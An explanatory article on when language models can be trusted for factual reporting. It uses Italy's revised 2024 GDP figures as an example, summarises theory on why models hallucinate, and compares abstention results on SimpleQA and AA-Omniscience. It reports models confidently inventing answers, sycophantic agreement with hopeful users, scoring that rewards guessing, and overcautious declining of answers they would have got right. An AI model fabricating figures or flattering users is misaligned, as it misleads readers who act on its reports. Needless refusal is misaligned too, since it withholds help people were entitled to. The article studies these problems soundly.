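# Using Language Models for Factual Reporting and Decision Support: When to Rely on Them and How to Check Them

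## What it means to rely on a language model for a fact

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to draft reports, answer questions about statistics, summarise documents and weigh decisions. Much of the output is good, but some of it is false, and the false sentences read just like the true ones. Anyone who wants to put a model's answer in a report, or act on it, needs to know where the answer came from and where it could have gone wrong.

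A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The program running the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. After "At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees", the token "Celsius" gets most of the probability because people have written that sentence so often. The answer is right, but the model did not look it up. A recalled fact is a statement that a model produces in this way, from its training alone.

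### One question with several true answers

The answer to "What was Italy's GDP growth in 2024?" changes when the official estimate is revised. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Istat, Italy's national statistics institute, publishes the official estimate, which is 1.1% as of December 2026. Ascari and Trezzi (2026) reported in *Il pil dell’anno dopo e quel puzzle ancora poco compreso* that Istat had raised it from 0.8% on 22 September.

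Someone who looked earlier would have found different figures for Italy's growth in 2024. In October 2024 the Bank of Italy expected 0.8%, according to ANSA's *Italy's 2024 growth 0.8% after Istat revision* (2024), although the headline makes this forecast read like a result. In January 2025 Istat (2025) put growth at 0.5% after adjusting for the calendar, because 2024 had four more working days than 2023. Prima Pagina News' *Istat* (2025) reported the first full annual estimate on 3 March 2025. Growth was 0.7% in volume, which excludes price changes, and 2.9% at current prices, which includes inflation. That September Istat's *Annual National Accounts* (2025) kept the 0.7% and lowered the figure at current prices to 2.7%. In March 2026 Istat's *Pil e indebitamento AP* (2026) put growth in volume at 0.8%.

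Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire che l'Istat "aggiorna" le sue stime* (2026) explains that Istat revises its estimates as slower or more complete data come in, usually every six months and for up to three years back. None of these official figures was therefore a blunder, and the figure for 2024 may well change again in March 2027. Osservatorio CPI's *I primi dati Istat sottostimano sistematicamente il Pil* reports that Istat's first estimates have understated the level of GDP for years, so an old figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

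A full answer would be that Italy's GDP grew by 1.1% in volume in 2024, according to the estimate Istat published on 22 September 2026. An answer of just "0.7%" would have been correct from March 2025 to March 2026.

### Three systems that could answer it

The first case is a model that answers from training alone. Its training text may contain the forecast, the calendar-corrected figure and several official estimates, along with many articles that repeat one of these figures, often unlabeled. Training turns all of this into probabilities. The 0.7% figure probably gets a higher probability than the others because it was the official number for a year. If the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text stops, is before September 2026, the text doesn't include the 1.1% figure. The question also doesn't specify which kind of growth the user means, and the answer may not either.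 Because the program usually picks among the likely tokens with some randomness, the same question can produce 0.7% one time and 0.8% another. Training also tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

A number that a language model recalls comes with no record of where it came from. Asking the model for its source does not fix this, because the model also recalls the source's name and may name the wrong release or one that never existed.

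The second system uses retrieval, which means fetching documents or records and putting them in the model's input before it answers. A search program compares the question with a collection of documents and selects the passages that match best. The input usually also includes an instruction to answer from those passages. The model still predicts tokens, but a passage containing "0.8%" now strongly influences the prediction. A statement is grounded if a named document in the input supports it, and a reader can check the statement against that document.

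Errors can enter before the model writes anything. The collection may lack the latest release, or the search may select an older one. Many search programs turn each passage into a long list of numbers that acts like a position on a map, with passages of similar meaning close together. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* points out that such a system is not guaranteed to extract the right data when several items sit close to each other. Istat's releases can be hard to tell apart this way because each one repeats much of the previous one's wording with new numbers. Cutting a document into passages can also separate a number from the heading that gives its year or measure.

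A model can misread a passage even when the right one is in its input. In Istat's March 2026 release, the GDP row of the revisions table reads +0.9, +1.0, -0.1, +0.8, +0.7, +0.1. Only the column headings show that the fourth number is the new estimate for 2024 and the fifth is the old one.

In the third system, the model writes a tool call, which is a request that another program, such as a database or a calculator, carries out. Here the request is a database query that names a series, a country and a year. The database returns a value, and the model writes a sentence around it. The value no longer comes from prediction, which removes one large source of error. But the model still predicts the query, which has to select constant rather than current prices, the whole year rather than a quarter, and Italy rather than the euro area. If the query names the wrong series, it still runs without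 an error.

The right series can also be out of date. FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, carries an OECD series on Italian GDP at constant prices. FRED's *National Accounts* page lists growth of 0.69264% for 2024, last updated on 16 February 2026, with no date given for the next update. A model could query this series and copy the result correctly and still report a figure with five decimal places that is two revisions behind. When it writes the answer, the model can also drop the unit, attach the wrong year or, if the query fails, fill the gap with a recalled number.

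So the first system might produce 0.7%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.69264%, all of which are genuine figures but out of date. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, argue that tools change the kinds of error a user faces and shift the work of verification without ending it. Their argument fits this case. With recall, the user has to doubt the number itself. With retrieval, the user has to doubt the choice and reading of the passage, and with a database, the query and the age of the data. Tools help because a person can inspect a passage, a query or an update date, whereas a recalled fact leaves nothing to inspect.

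### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. The model produces it by the same procedure it uses to produce true statements, although the word suggests a breakdown. People use the term both for statements that are false about the world and for statements that are unfaithful to a document supplied by the user or a search program. Sharpton and colleagues give examples that fit each use: a reference to a publication that does not exist, and a summary that credits a real paper with findings it does not contain.

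Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose a user pastes in Istat's March 2026 release and asks what growth it gives for 2024. The answer "1.1%" matches the current official estimate but misreports the release, which gives 0.8%. The reverse happens when the document is wrong. Il Post wrote that in September 2026 Istat had raised the 2024 figure from 0.7% to 1.1%. A model that repeats this reports the article accurately but gets the starting figure wrong, because Istat had already revised it to 0.8% in March.

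Comparing the answer with the supplied document catches the stray 1.1% but misses the mistaken 0.7%. Catching that error requires another source, preferably the one that produced the number. Neither comparison helps much when a true figure answers a different question, as 2.9% does for a reader who wanted growth after inflation.

### Five roles for a model

The same model can do quite different jobs, and what the user has to trust depends on the job.

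A model used as a *source of facts* answers from its training, and the user accepts the answer. The user must trust that the training text was correct and recent, that the model reproduces it accurately, and that a term such as "growth" means the same thing in the answer as in the question, because nothing on the screen helps to check any of this.

When the model serves as an *interface to a database*, the facts come from the database, so the user mainly trusts the people who maintain it. The user still relies on the model to translate the question into a query and the result into a sentence. Someone who can read the query can check the first translation, but most readers of the finished report cannot.

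A *drafter from supplied material* turns documents it is given into prose. The user is responsible for the documents and trusts the model to represent them faithfully. It is easier to forget that the user also trusts the model to choose what to include. A draft on Istat's March 2026 release might accurately state that growth for 2024 was revised up slightly, from 0.7% to 0.8%. But the same release also revised investment for 2024 from a 0.5% rise to a 3.1% fall, and construction output from a 1.1% rise to a 4.3% fall. A draft that omitted those revisions could pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still give readers the impression that little had changed.

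A *checker* judges whether a claim is true, ideally against evidence in its input. A claim is one statement small enough to be true or false by itself. The user has to trust the checker to flag false claims without flagging true ones. A checker that worked from recall, with a knowledge cutoff in early 2026, could flag the correct figure of 1.1% and pass the outdated 0.7%. It may also share the drafting model's mistakes if both were trained on the same text. Sharpton and colleagues therefore treat agreement between models as weak evidence of accuracy, and disagreement as a useful sign of where to check.

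The *adviser* recommends what to do, and this role requires the most trust from the user. Decision support means using a model's analysis or recommendation to help a person choose. The facts, the reasoning from them, and the assumptions about what the person wants must all be right. Italy's budget shows how a correct fact can lead to bad advice. The European Union has Italy under a procedure for excessive deficits, and to leave it Italy needed a 2025 deficit below 3% of GDP. In September 2026 Istat raised its estimate of 2025 GDP at current prices by almost €7 billion. Il Post reported that Istat also raised its estimate of the deficit, so the ratio edged up from 3.07% to 3.08%. A model given only the GDP revision might wrongly infer that the ratio had fallen and Italy had more room to spend. Ascari and Trezzi add that even a ratio below 3% would not have let Italy spend freely, since EU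 rules limit the path of net spending after a country leaves the procedure.

Unlike a database, a language model also tends to agree with the user, a result of training called sycophancy. An official who asks hopefully whether there is room for a tax cut may get a more encouraging answer than the figures justify.

One product often plays several of these roles in a single reply. A chat assistant may take its first sentence from a retrieved document and its second from recall, then end with a recommendation, all in the same tone. With no sign of the switch, a user may believe every number came from a database when some were recalled.

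### Why errors in reporting cost so much

People act on reports, sometimes on very small differences in the reported figures. Italy stayed in the EU's deficit procedure because its deficit ratio was 0.08 percentage points above the limit. Each member state's contribution to the EU budget depends on its gross national income, which is also an estimate that statisticians revise.

The errors are also hard to notice. "0.7%" looks as plausible as "1.1%", and the sentence around it reads just as smoothly with either figure. The people who gain most from a model's help are often badly placed to check it. Sharpton and colleagues point out that life scientists with little training in statistics benefit from the help because they lack expertise, which also makes it difficult for them to verify.

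Copying can also spread errors. The same guide warns that an error in biomedical research can pass through systematic reviews and clinical guidelines into patient care. A statistic is copied in much the same way, from a briefing to a speech to a news story, and tends to lose its date and definition. A later reader who finds it in five places may mistake the copies for five independent confirmations. When Istat publishes a revision, the copies don't change, and some may end up in the next model's training text or document collection.

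Users don't have time to check every sentence with equal care. Sharpton and colleagues propose matching the effort to the risk, judged by how easily the user can verify the output, how much the user knows about the subject and how much harm an error would do. By these criteria, "Italy's economy grew by 0.7% in 2024" needs little checking in a private note, but someone should check it against Istat's latest release before it goes into a budget document.

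## Why models guess, and how they can be made to decline

A language model that lacks a fact will often supply one anyway. In November 2025, three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for, and all gave wrong answers instead of saying they did not know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 Nature paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes such answers to two causes. Learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable at first. Later, the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

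### Why predicting text produces false statements

Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. False sentences in that text cause some errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence were true.

Their proof is a reduction, an argument that one task (writing a valid text) is at least as hard as another (labelling a finished text as valid or false). The labelling test is an even mix of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and false texts, drawn at random from all the plausible false ones.

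Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. Call the number of plausible false texts |E| and the number of valid ones |V|. A text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as "false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then show that

writing error rate ≥ 2 × labelling error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of calibration. For all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because as long as it exists, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

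The factor of 2 comes from the even mix of valid and false texts in the labelling test. If the model gives a false text more than the cut-off probability, it writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the model gives some valid texts less than the cut-off probability, a calibrated model still has to place a matching amount of probability below the cut-off. At most |V|/|E| of that amount can go to valid texts, and the rest goes to false ones.

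Suppose, for example, that the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date false, which is wrong only for the true birthday. Because the true birthday makes up half the test, the labelling error rate is one half. Doubling that gives 1, and since δ is zero here, subtracting 1/364 leaves a minimum writing error of 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

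### Which facts are at risk

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model makes fewer such errors as it sees more text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and learning a million of them doesn't help with the next one. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

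How close the guaranteed minimum error rate is to 20% depends heavily on the amount of training text. With a billion examples, the correction for the 364 possible wrong dates subtracts half a percentage point and the correction for sample size subtracts another half, which leaves 19%. With a million examples, the correction for sample size grows to almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%.

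This bound concerns errors on facts the model has never seen, not on facts it has seen once, which it can memorise. The facts seen once are used to estimate how many unseen facts there are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the fish in a large catch belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is about one in five.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the proof with a thought experiment. Training cannot depend on an answer that never appeared in the text, so one can imagine drawing the right answer at random after training, and no model can predict that draw better than chance. The supplement also describes a simple calibrated program that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. Its error rate is close to s, so the minimum error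 rate in this setting cannot be much higher than s.

Country capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in the training data, so s is about zero and the bound does not imply any errors, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. For the same reason, they are more reliable on Einstein's birthday than on that of someone mentioned only in an obituary. In reporting work, a country's headline growth rate is also repeated often, while one line of a small town's budget may appear only once. But repetition helps only if the reported value stays the same. The theorem assumes one right answer and error-free text, whereas Italy's growth for 2024 was published many times with different values.

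A low value of s also does not guarantee accuracy, because the bound only sets a minimum error rate. Models have often invented references, even though publications are mentioned repeatedly on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Models miscount the letters in a word for a related reason, since they work with tokens rather than letters.

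In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory experimentally on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, and on language models that learned from examples in their input. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once and measured the effect on hallucination, then held that share constant and varied the miscalibration. According to Kalai and colleagues, the results largely confirm the predicted relationship.

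### What the bounds leave open

Several assumptions behind these bounds make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Real training text contains errors, facts can be worded in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the training text. Dropping these assumptions would probably raise the error rate.

The inequality holds for any model, but only pretraining gives a reason to expect a small calibration error, δ. Further training can make δ large, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero. For example, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that has finished its training *should* be poorly calibrated, since it should not hallucinate. A search tool also changes the situation, by adding facts to the input that were not in the training text.

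The scope of the theorem has caused some confusion. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wrote in an earlier preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that their error analysis also covered models that reason or search, but the Nature version presents it as an analysis of pretraining. So the theorem does not prove that a finished product with search must hallucinate at some fixed rate. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain, meaning decline to answer or say that it doesn't know.

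### Why accuracy scores reward a guess

Pretrained models guess, and many finished models still do, even though they could decline. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while declining scores zero. Giving an answer never has a lower expected score than declining, however unlikely the answer is to be right, and some answer always has a higher one.

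"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests of language models and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was small. WildBench grades replies from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a fabricated answer could outscore "I don't know". Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so guessing tends to persist when it raises them.

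Two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a Mexican politician was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right, 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. By accuracy alone o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. (OpenAI's own summary has somewhat different figures, from a separate run, with the same pattern.)

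### When an answer is worth giving

The remedy is to charge for errors, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

The answer is worth giving when this expected score is above zero, which means p > L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call L/(1 + L) the threshold, t. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing is always worthwhile. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

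If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one carries a penalty of 3, an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Declining scores 0, so the model should decline, even though the answer is probably right. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer.

The same rule works without negative marks. A test can give 1 point for a right answer, t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, it makes sense to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

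L depends on how the answer will be used, so the formula can't supply it. A wrong expansion of an acronym in a private note does little harm, but a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone. Whoever commissions a report has to decide how bad a false figure would be compared with the value of a right one. If a false figure would be 19 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 95%.

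### Telling the model what an error costs

A model can apply this threshold only if it is told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. Simply asking a model not to guess may achieve little. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

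A February 2026 test of the idea used four models and the SimpleQA questions. The models first answered with no scoring rule, and then a simple method for reducing hallucinations was applied. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands. Otherwise the reply becomes "I don't know". The same comparison also works as a general check on drafts.

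The results below are percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by one or two percentage points because of rounding.

| Model | Single answer: right / wrong / declined | Two-answer method: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
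| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

Errors and accuracy both fell for every model. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst tradeoff, with 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. Even that is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. But all four models would have scored lower on an accuracy leaderboard, which gives developers a reason to leave the method out.

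Next they added the scoring rule to each question, worded as credit for declining. Under a penalty of 1, this alone raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Gemini 3 Pro gained least, from 0.43 to 0.46. Adding the two-answer method raised all four models' scores further, to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.30 for GPT-5.

When the rule imposed no penalty, declining was pointless, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. This modified method also raised accuracy slightly. The experiment was not designed to rank the four models, which ran on default settings at different costs. It covers short questions with one agreed answer, and many sentences in a statistical report are harder to grade.

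Someone setting up a model for reporting can use the open rubric in the instructions, stating the penalty for a false figure, the resulting confidence threshold and the exact words to use when the model declines, such as "no figure found". The report template also needs to accept those words, because a form that requires a number in every box encourages guessing, just as an accuracy-only exam does.

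### Training a model to decline

An instruction works only as well as the model's training allows. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text is not enough, since the theorem already allows for such examples. A pretrained model learns how often writers decline a certain kind of question. If people who write about birthdays nearly always give a date, the model will nearly always give one too, whether or not it has seen the right one. Declining has to depend on which facts the model lacks, and text written by other people doesn't show that.

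Later training can teach a model to decline when its answer is too likely to be wrong. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, this strengthens guessing, for the same reason that an accuracy test rewards it. If a wrong answer instead scores −3 and "I don't know" scores 0, answering questions the model gets right 60% of the time scores −0.6 on average, so training should favour declining. The average rises to +0.6 for questions it gets right 90% of the time, so training should favour answering them.

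The score can also come from people, who compare two answers and pick the better one. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters tend to prefer complete, confident answers to hedged ones, and that this teaches models to sound sure whatever the evidence. The argument is plausible, but DeVilling offers no experiment of his own and goes too far in treating the training as indifferent to truth. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences has reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. DeVilling also proposes a more modest remedy, which is to have raters mark down unjustified certainty.

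Training a model on more facts does not replace training it to decline. The preprint cites 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that training a model on new information could lower its hallucination rate at first and raise it later. Larger models are not necessarily better at declining either. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that cannot read Māori can simply decline, while a model that can read some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

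### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A model can also include a level of confidence with its answer, instead of declining or answering without qualification. This helps only if the stated confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

In the February 2026 experiment, all four models had negative average scores when they gave a single answer under penalties of 3 and 9, even with the rule stated in the question. They would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right under a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% under a penalty of 9. A well-calibrated model would have been well above those levels, because it would have withheld any answer it was less than 75% or 90% sure of, and many of its remaining answers would have been near certain.

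Models' stated percentages had been poorly calibrated before that. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, also measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that most models on its leaderboard in mid-2025 had a calibration error above 70%. They add that this measure can mislead in both directions. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, while one that gives only right answers with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration.

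A model's stated confidence still carries some information. Models declined more often as the stated penalty for errors rose, and the two-answer method could not have removed so many errors unless the models' answers partly reflected their uncertainty. Using stated confidence to rank claims and check the least certain first is safer than reading "90%" as a probability. Anyone who needs real probabilities should first test the model on a few hundred similar questions with known answers.

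A model's wording can also hide how confident it is. DeVilling imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", a reader has no warning that three in ten are wrong. DeVilling suggests stating answers plainly above 90% confidence, adding a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and opening with an admission of doubt below 60%. A reporting team could adopt a scale like this, provided it has checked that the model's percentages match how often it is right.

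### What developers' rules say

Developers now publish rules for how their models should handle uncertainty. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI (2025) wants its models to behave, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and more explicitly when an error could do serious harm.

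Some of the detailed rules matter for reporting. The model should round numbers it is unsure of, writing "over 100 species" instead of "127 species", and leave out doubtful details that the answer doesn't need. It should search when its information may be out of date. For example, if asked for Paraguay's population, it should look up a current estimate instead of reciting the 2022 census. It should express doubt in ordinary words unless the user asks for percentages.

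Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's ranking vague, and it is too vague for choosing a threshold. It puts a wrong answer below no answer but doesn't specify how far below. Penalties of 0.1 and 10 for a wrong answer both fit the ranking, but they imply thresholds of 9% and 91%.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) has no such ranking. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, so needless hedging is also a fault. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone as a breach of honesty.

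Such documents describe what a developer is aiming for, and models follow them imperfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight conversations by importance or by how often such cases come up. The overall score also covers everything from tone to safety, so it doesn't measure how often a model admits ignorance when it should.

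### What declining too often costs

A model that never answers makes no errors, but it isn't useful. Under OpenAI's rules, replying "This question is too hard for me" to a difficult mathematics problem is a violation, and honestly reporting a failed attempt is a smaller fault. In its guidance on requests that might cause harm, Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

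Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's answers with and without an instruction to make its best guess. With the instruction, the model rarely declined to answer. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Declining had therefore lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

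Declining to answer had a bigger downside for Claude Opus 4.5. With the same kind of instruction, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while its errors could have risen by at most 24 points. It had therefore been withholding one right answer for every two or three wrong ones it avoided. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, and on easier questions a cautious model would withhold even more right answers.

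The threshold formula assumed that declining scores zero, but a missing answer can delay a decision or send an analyst off to search for an hour. If declining instead loses c points, an answer is worth giving when p > (L − c)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 1 for declining, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The answer that was 60% likely to be right still has an expected score of −0.6, but declining now scores −1, so the model should give the answer and mark it as uncertain.

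How a model declines affects the size of c. OpenAI's rules give the example of a user asking for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character string that a program can compute but a model is very unlikely to guess. In the recommended reply, the model says it is uncertain and names a tool that will compute the hash. In a report on Italy's economy, the equivalent would be "no figure found for 2024 after the March 2026 release; check Istat's September revision", which leaves the analyst a few minutes' work.

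## Measuring how often a model is wrong

An error rate means little unless the reader knows which questions the model answered and what the rate is a share of. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in late 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of recalled facts. Its error rate on that test can correctly be given as 12%, 13% or 57%, depending on which total the errors are divided by.

### What AA-Omniscience asks

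Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares language models, runs the test. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model gets no documents or search tool. The instructions tell it to give only the answer and to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The instructions don't specify how much better, so the test is not quite the "open rubric" that Kalai and colleagues want.

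*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions. A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, reworded or dropped ambiguous ones, and removed those that leading models found too easy. The scores therefore overstate how often a model errs on everyday questions. All the questions are in English and many of the sources are American or British, so a good score is weak evidence that a model is reliable on, say, Italian local government.

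Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, and version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, which could end up in a model's training text. It also added new questions and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one because the easy questions are gone.

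Another language model grades the answers. In the paper's examples, where the reference answer for coal coke is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. Consistent grading rules are hard to write, as the paper's instructions show. If the reference answer is 100 million, "100.2 million" counts as correct, but if it is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct. A height of 1.75 metres passes when the reference answer is 1.73. These inconsistencies probably have little effect on a total over thousands of questions, but a grader that lenient would be useless for grading growth rates.

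### Three scores from the same answers

Call the number of correct answers c, partially correct ones p, incorrect ones i, and questions the model declined a. Jackson and colleagues define three scores:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that declines every question scores zero, and in November 2025 only three of 36 models scored higher than that. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. That works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of about −10.

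A year later the scores are much higher, even on the harder set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong. It gives partially correct answers to the other 9 or declines to answer them.

| Question about Fable 5.2 | Calculation | Result |
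|---|---|---|
| How many of all the questions does it get wrong? | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| How many of the answers it gives are wrong? | 12 / (79 + 12) | 13% |
| When it doesn't give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? (hallucination rate) | 12 / (12 + 9) | 57% |

Because the published scores are rounded, the hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The 13% figure leaves out partially correct answers and would be slightly lower if it included them.

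The 13% is the relevant figure for someone reading an answer, because the model has already answered. The 57% applies only when the model lacks the right answer. A reader who took it as the share of the model's answers that are false would overstate the error rate more than fourfold.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5 of the 9 questions per 100 that it now declines or gets partially right. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but these would be 12 of the 16 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 12 of 21, so the rate would rise from 57% to 75%. Anyone comparing two models should therefore work out the number of wrong answers from two of the published scores rather than rely on the hallucination rate alone.

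### Knowing more or guessing less

Two of Google's models have by far the lowest hallucination rates among large models. Artificial Analysis reports about 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. LFM3-1.7B ranks third at 8%. It is so small that it probably knows few of the answers, but it can still get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

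The 4% hallucination rate therefore has to be read together with accuracy. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Both Gemini models score 64 or less, which with a 4% hallucination rate means an accuracy of at most about 66%, so they answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. They also give far fewer wrong answers, at most 4 per 100 questions.

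The better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer loses L points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L per 100 questions. The table compares it with a model that has a 4% hallucination rate, at three assumed levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of the cautious model | Its wrong answers per 100 questions | Penalty at which it overtakes Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
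| 50% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 35% | 2.6 | 4.7 |

For a brainstorming session, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 is the better choice. If a false figure does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model scores higher in all three rows. Fable 5.2 would then score −29, which is worse than answering nothing. These scores are for hard questions without search, and count a declined question as harmless.

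Hallucination rates depend on the effort setting as well as the model. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, nearly three times its rate at medium effort (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

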